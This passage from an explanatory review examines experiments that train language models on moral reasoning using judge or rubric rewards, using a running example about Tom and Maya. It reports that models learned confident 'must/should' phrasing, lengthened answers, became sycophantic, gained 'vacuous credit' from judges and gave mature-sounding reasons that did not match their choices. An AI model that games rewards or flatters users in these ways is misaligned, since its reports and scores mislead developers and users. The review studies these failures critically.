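The model saw every prompt twice during training, so the researchers could compare its earlier and later answers to the same dilemma. In the later answers, "must" and "should" were 24% to 49% more common, depending on the framework. "Because", "though" and "even if" became rarer, and sentences became shorter. For a dilemma about execution, the model wrote in an early answer that people have dignity *because* they are rational, and in a later one that "we must move beyond sentimentality". "Can", "may" and "might" also became more common under four of the five frameworks, so the model did not simply become dogmatic.

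The judge seems to have caused much of this shift. Among answers to the same prompt, "must" and "should" correlated more strongly with higher rewards than any other stylistic feature the researchers tracked. This is only a correlation, though, and stronger arguments may contain more of these words. The same style appeared whichever framework the model was using, and Kantian vocabulary even declined when the prompt asked for Kantian ethics, so the model had learned a way of speaking more than a moral theory.

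The rhetorical part of the taxonomy is probably not to blame, because the judge's overall preference followed its view of rhetoric least closely (a correlation of 0.53). It followed dialectical quality most closely (0.94), which includes whether an argument helps to resolve the issue. A confident answer about what Tom must do may appear to resolve it. If the judge favored such answers for that reason, separating logic from rhetoric in its instructions was not enough to keep style out of the reward.

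The average answer also grew from 780 to 1,078 words, despite the penalty for length. The penalty compared each answer only with the other seven, so it had no effect when all eight grew together. A developer could avoid this by penalising length relative to a fixed number of words.

### Variations, a cheaper alternative and the limits

The researchers trained two other versions. One learned from synthetic dilemmas instead of scenes from novels and picked up most of the same style, so the style probably didn't come from nineteenth-century prose. In the other version, training also shaped the private reasoning. This version regained about two thirds of the lost accuracy on fables but accepted the user's framing even more often, by 5.8 percentage points. It reasoned at greater length about the posts, but the extra reasoning didn't lead it to question what users told it. Both versions gave verdicts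 about as steady as the main one's, and both were about four points more sycophantic.

The researchers also tried leaving the model untrained and putting four worked examples in the prompt. Some examples were random, while others targeted the problem under test, such as sycophancy:

| | No training | Training | Four random examples | Four targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed with the order | 14.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
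| Moral sycophancy | 45.3% | 44.0% | 48.8% | 26.8% |
| Framing acceptance | 5.2% | 7.5% | 81.4% | 29.0% |

Even random examples steadied the verdicts more than training did, which is a good reason not to treat steadiness as a sign of better reasoning. Only the targeted examples reduced sycophancy, but they also raised framing acceptance to 29.0% and led the model to call 32 of 587 clear-cut scenarios impossible to resolve, compared with five when it had no examples.

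These results come from one small model, and the researchers trained each version only once. The split between steadiness and judgment appeared in all three versions, which makes a chance result less likely, but a larger model might behave differently. The researchers also can't separate the effect of rewarding arguments from the effect of a model judging itself, since a model may favour answers that sound like its own.

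The experiment did not train on *people's* evaluations of arguments, so it is only weak evidence against doing that. It is stronger evidence against the common shortcut of using a judge as a reward after checking that it agrees with public ratings. The obvious next experiment would use the same dilemmas with a fixed judge, such as the one trained on specialists' ratings. If framing acceptance still rose, self-judging could not be the whole explanation.

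### Rewarding the reasoning of a chosen framework

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) chose the ethical framework in advance, so they didn't need to judge arguments. They had Claude Sonnet 4 reason through each of the 680 ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios as a utilitarian, as a deontologist (someone who puts duties first) and as a virtue ethicist, and used its choices as the labels. In one scenario, a soldier must decide whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. Claude chose to kill him when reasoning as a utilitarian, but not when reasoning as a deontologist or a virtue ethicist.

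An and Du trained a separate copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, for each framework. They used 119 scenarios on which the frameworks disagreed and kept 50 others for testing. A copy earned 3 points for the choice that matched its framework. It lost 1 point for the other choice and 3 points if its choice was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each word in its reasoning that appeared on a list for the framework, up to 2 points.

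Because of the maximum, the right choice with none of these words (3 points) always beats the wrong choice with many of them (1 point). But among answers with the right choice, seven listed words raise the reward from 3 to 5, whether or not they form an argument. A deontological copy could raise its reward by mentioning duty a few times in a reply to Tom, without explaining what he owes Maya.

The test prompts did not mention any framework. The researchers scored how strongly a model's choices favoured one framework over the other two. The utilitarian copy's score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the deontological copy's from 0.207 to 0.657. The virtue copy's score never rose above its starting value of 0.586, perhaps because the original model already leaned that way. These are each copy's best test scores from any point in training, so they are probably somewhat inflated.

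The result is encouraging for anyone who wants a model to apply a moral outlook to new cases, but it provides much less evidence about arguments, because the test measured only choices. There is also no way to tell whether the bonus for vocabulary helped, because no copy was trained on choices alone. People had earlier identified the MoralChoice scenarios as ambiguous, but nobody evaluated the reasoning that Claude or the trained copies produced.

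### Rewarding agreement

In *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues rewarded models for the result of a discussion. Two copies of Qwen3-14B received one of 1,100 synthetic dilemmas and were assigned opposed outlooks, such as strict respect for rules and willingness to improvise. They had up to seven rounds to agree on a plan. GPT-4o-mini decided whether they had agreed and, if so, scored a summary of the plan from 0 to 5. If they failed to agree, the reward was zero.

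The score measured "Collective Agency", an objective the researchers define in terms of knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. The reward depended on the final summary, but training adjusted the model's contributions to the preceding discussion.

During training, the share of discussions that ended in agreement rose from about 91% to 97%. GPT-5.2 then compared the trained and original models' answers to new conflicts. When the answers were generated with the usual randomness, it preferred the trained model's in 63.0% of the comparisons where it had a consistent preference. A third model, trained towards the same objective without negotiation, beat the original in only 41.8%. The trained model therefore seems to have learned something about handling conflict from negotiation that it would not have learned from the objective alone, at least as judged by GPT-5.2.

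In one test case, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. The trained model advised the therapist to guide the client towards voluntarily confessing to the authorities. The original model suggested an anonymous disclosure through a legal intermediary. GPT-5.2 preferred the first answer, partly because the second contained an overconfident promise that the innocent person would go free. But the first answer contained the same promise, and it would fail just as badly if the client refused to confess.

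Because models score zero when they fail to agree, this method also rewards giving in. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may mean premature compromise, and that they did no human evaluation. The DeepMind team removed dilemmas that allowed a compromise, while this method rewards finding one. Each choice suits some real cases. Tom may well be able to give Maya an honest opinion kindly, but if she asks him directly whether she should quit, he has to choose whether to answer.

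### Scoring reasoning against expert criteria

None of these three experiments used people's evaluations of arguments as the reward, and their results are hard to compare because they measured success in different ways. Snoswell and colleagues argue that tests should measure whether a model is reasonable. They consider an agent reasonable if its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it can justify them with adequate reasons, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. Of these properties, the DeepMind training improved only the consistent treatment of similar cases, and only in a narrow form.

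Snoswell and colleagues also think better tests could lead to better training. Checking an argument is usually easier than producing one, so a model that can recognise good moral reasoning could supply the reward for training another model. They call for collections of good reasoning under many moral theories to train such a checker.

*MoReBench* (2025) is the largest attempt so far to write down what good moral reasoning should include. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy, most with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, and a second expert reviewed each set. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). For Tom's question, an expert might give +3 for recognising that Maya plans to quit her job and −3 for advising him to lie without considering her income. A judge model then marks which criteria an answer meets.

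Arguments for opposite verdicts can score about equally well on these criteria. In a test on 30 cases, some experts argued carefully for one conclusion and others for the opposite one. Their arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55 respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. The criteria also distinguished good arguments from ones the experts had written to be mediocre or poor.

Experts trying to write well in about 500 words earned only around half of the available credit, so a model could outscore them by mentioning more considerations, even if it weighed them badly. When the developers scored models' written reasoning, smaller models often beat larger ones from the same company, apparently because they wrote more. After correcting for length, the larger models scored higher in most model families.

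The 14 models in the original test, all from 2025, met roughly four fifths of the criteria about avoiding harm, but fewer than half of those about weighing considerations against one another. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) think that the test underrated the models, because a sensible answer doesn't mention everything relevant. They therefore asked models to write lists of criteria, as the experts had. The lists from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the experts' points, compared with 68% to 72% for the same models' ordinary answers.

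Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the experts' criteria broke the benchmark's own rule about how general they should be. Rewriting those criteria raised models' scores by 18.4 points on average, a large change to come from wording alone. A model trained on the original criteria would have learned from the same flaws.

Their comparison has a weakness, however. The list from Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81% of the experts' points. Small models may be nearly as good as large ones at identifying what matters in a dilemma, or a long list may make it easy for a judge to find a match. Listing considerations also leaves out weighing them, which Zhu and Lazar accept is a separate skill.

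### Training on the experts' criteria

*Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns these criteria into a reward, so human standards for moral reasoning shape the training more directly than in the other experiments. The reward is the weighted share of the good criteria that an answer meets, minus the weighted share of the bad ones. An answer that earns 15 of 20 possible points for good features and 1 of 5 for bad ones gets 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55.

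The most effective of five training methods raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 0.37 to 0.67 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.44 to 0.69. The experts never rated the models' answers, though. GPT-5 applied the criteria to a sample of answers, and a much smaller judge model learned to imitate GPT-5. The two agreed 87% of the time on new answers to the main scenarios and 69% of the time on scenarios that called for a particular moral theory.

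High-scoring answers to moral questions resembled one another more than high-scoring solutions to mathematics problems did, although the researchers had expected moral questions to reward a wide variety of answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training for moral reasoning doesn't need special methods to preserve variety. Their data also fit a less encouraging explanation, that the best way to satisfy twenty-odd criteria is to write one kind of thorough, balanced essay.

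Training on criteria also encourages a particular kind of reward hacking. *MetaRubric* (2026) identifies "vacuous credit", in which a judge gives an answer a high score on a criterion even though the answer lacks the information or action the criterion requires. A reply to Tom might promise to "carefully consider Maya's financial position" but never mention her savings. Nobody has yet reported whether the models trained on the MoReBench criteria became less sycophantic or better at questioning a user's framing.

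### Mature language and the choices behind it

A model could learn to write what experts look for without basing its decisions on what it writes. Snoswell and colleagues found that none of the 69 papers in their survey had tested whether a model's stated reasons were the real basis for its verdict.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) looked for mismatches between the moral reasons models give and the choices they make. It used psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. Judge models assigned a stage to more than 600 answers by 13 models to six classic dilemmas. The two highest stages accounted for 86% of the answers, compared with about 20% of adults' reasoning. Some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers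 considered typical of lower stages.

Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism" and suspect that training on human approval teaches models the language of mature morality without the substance. They acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is only correlational. The argument may also be circular, because Kohlberg defined his highest stages in terms of rights and universal principles, which such training also tends to reward. The judges had similar training, and the researchers did not check their ratings against human ones.

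Another problem with the mismatch between reasons and choices is that it depends on assigning a stage to the choice itself, which is questionable. Kohlberg's stages describe reasons, and people at the same stage can make opposite choices. In the best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz can steal a drug to save his wife's life, and someone can appeal to universal principles to argue for or against stealing it. Reasons and choices were also closely related for most of the models. The study is better evidence that models can easily produce mature-sounding language than that their choices are unrelated to it.

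A more direct test is to change a fact that the model has cited. If a model advises Tom to be honest because Maya is about to quit her job, a researcher can ask again but say that Maya is keeping her job. If the advice and its confidence stay exactly the same, her plan to quit probably wasn't the reason for the advice.

### When the format determines the score

In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested models on moral arguments without using verdicts. They took arguments from three encyclopedia articles on moral theories, gave models either the premises or the conclusion, and asked for the missing part. One argument concerns a machine that would guarantee a life of pleasure cut off from reality. The model is told that refusing the machine is not irrational, because friendship and knowledge have value of their own, and has to conclude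 that pleasure isn't the only thing with intrinsic value.

Twelve leading models scored between 0.39 and 0.51, where 1 is perfect. The score combines precision (the share of the model's claims that are right) with recall (the share of the right claims that the model found). Models often listed several possible conclusions, which lowered their scores. A model that lists the right conclusion along with three wrong ones has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, so it scores only 2 × 0.25 × 1/(0.25 + 1) = 0.40.

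When the researchers told models how many premises to find, Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 0.51 to 0.66 on those questions. Five models each scored between 0.65 and 0.68 with their best format. These scores overstate the models' performance because the researchers picked each format after seeing the results. When they used the same improved format for every model, the average rose only from 0.51 to 0.58.

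The test is a small pilot. The judge agreed only moderately with a human rater, and nobody has measured how well people would do on the test. Removing the source text hardly lowered the models' scores and sometimes raised them, so the models were probably recalling famous arguments from their earlier training. Even so, the pilot is a useful warning about rewards, because a model trained on the original scores could have raised its scores a great deal by learning to give shorter lists.

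To test whether moral training has worked, a developer should therefore vary the format and the substance separately. In Tom's case, swapping the order of the options should leave the advice unchanged. If Tom then claims that Maya has two years of savings, but has also pasted in a message in which she mentions three months' worth, a model with better judgment would notice the conflict and ask about it.

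Human specialists should also judge the arguments themselves. They could compare a model's arguments from before and after training, without knowing which are which, both in the original wording and in plain rewrites like those suggested earlier. If they prefer the arguments from after training only in the original wording, the model has mainly learned to sound better.
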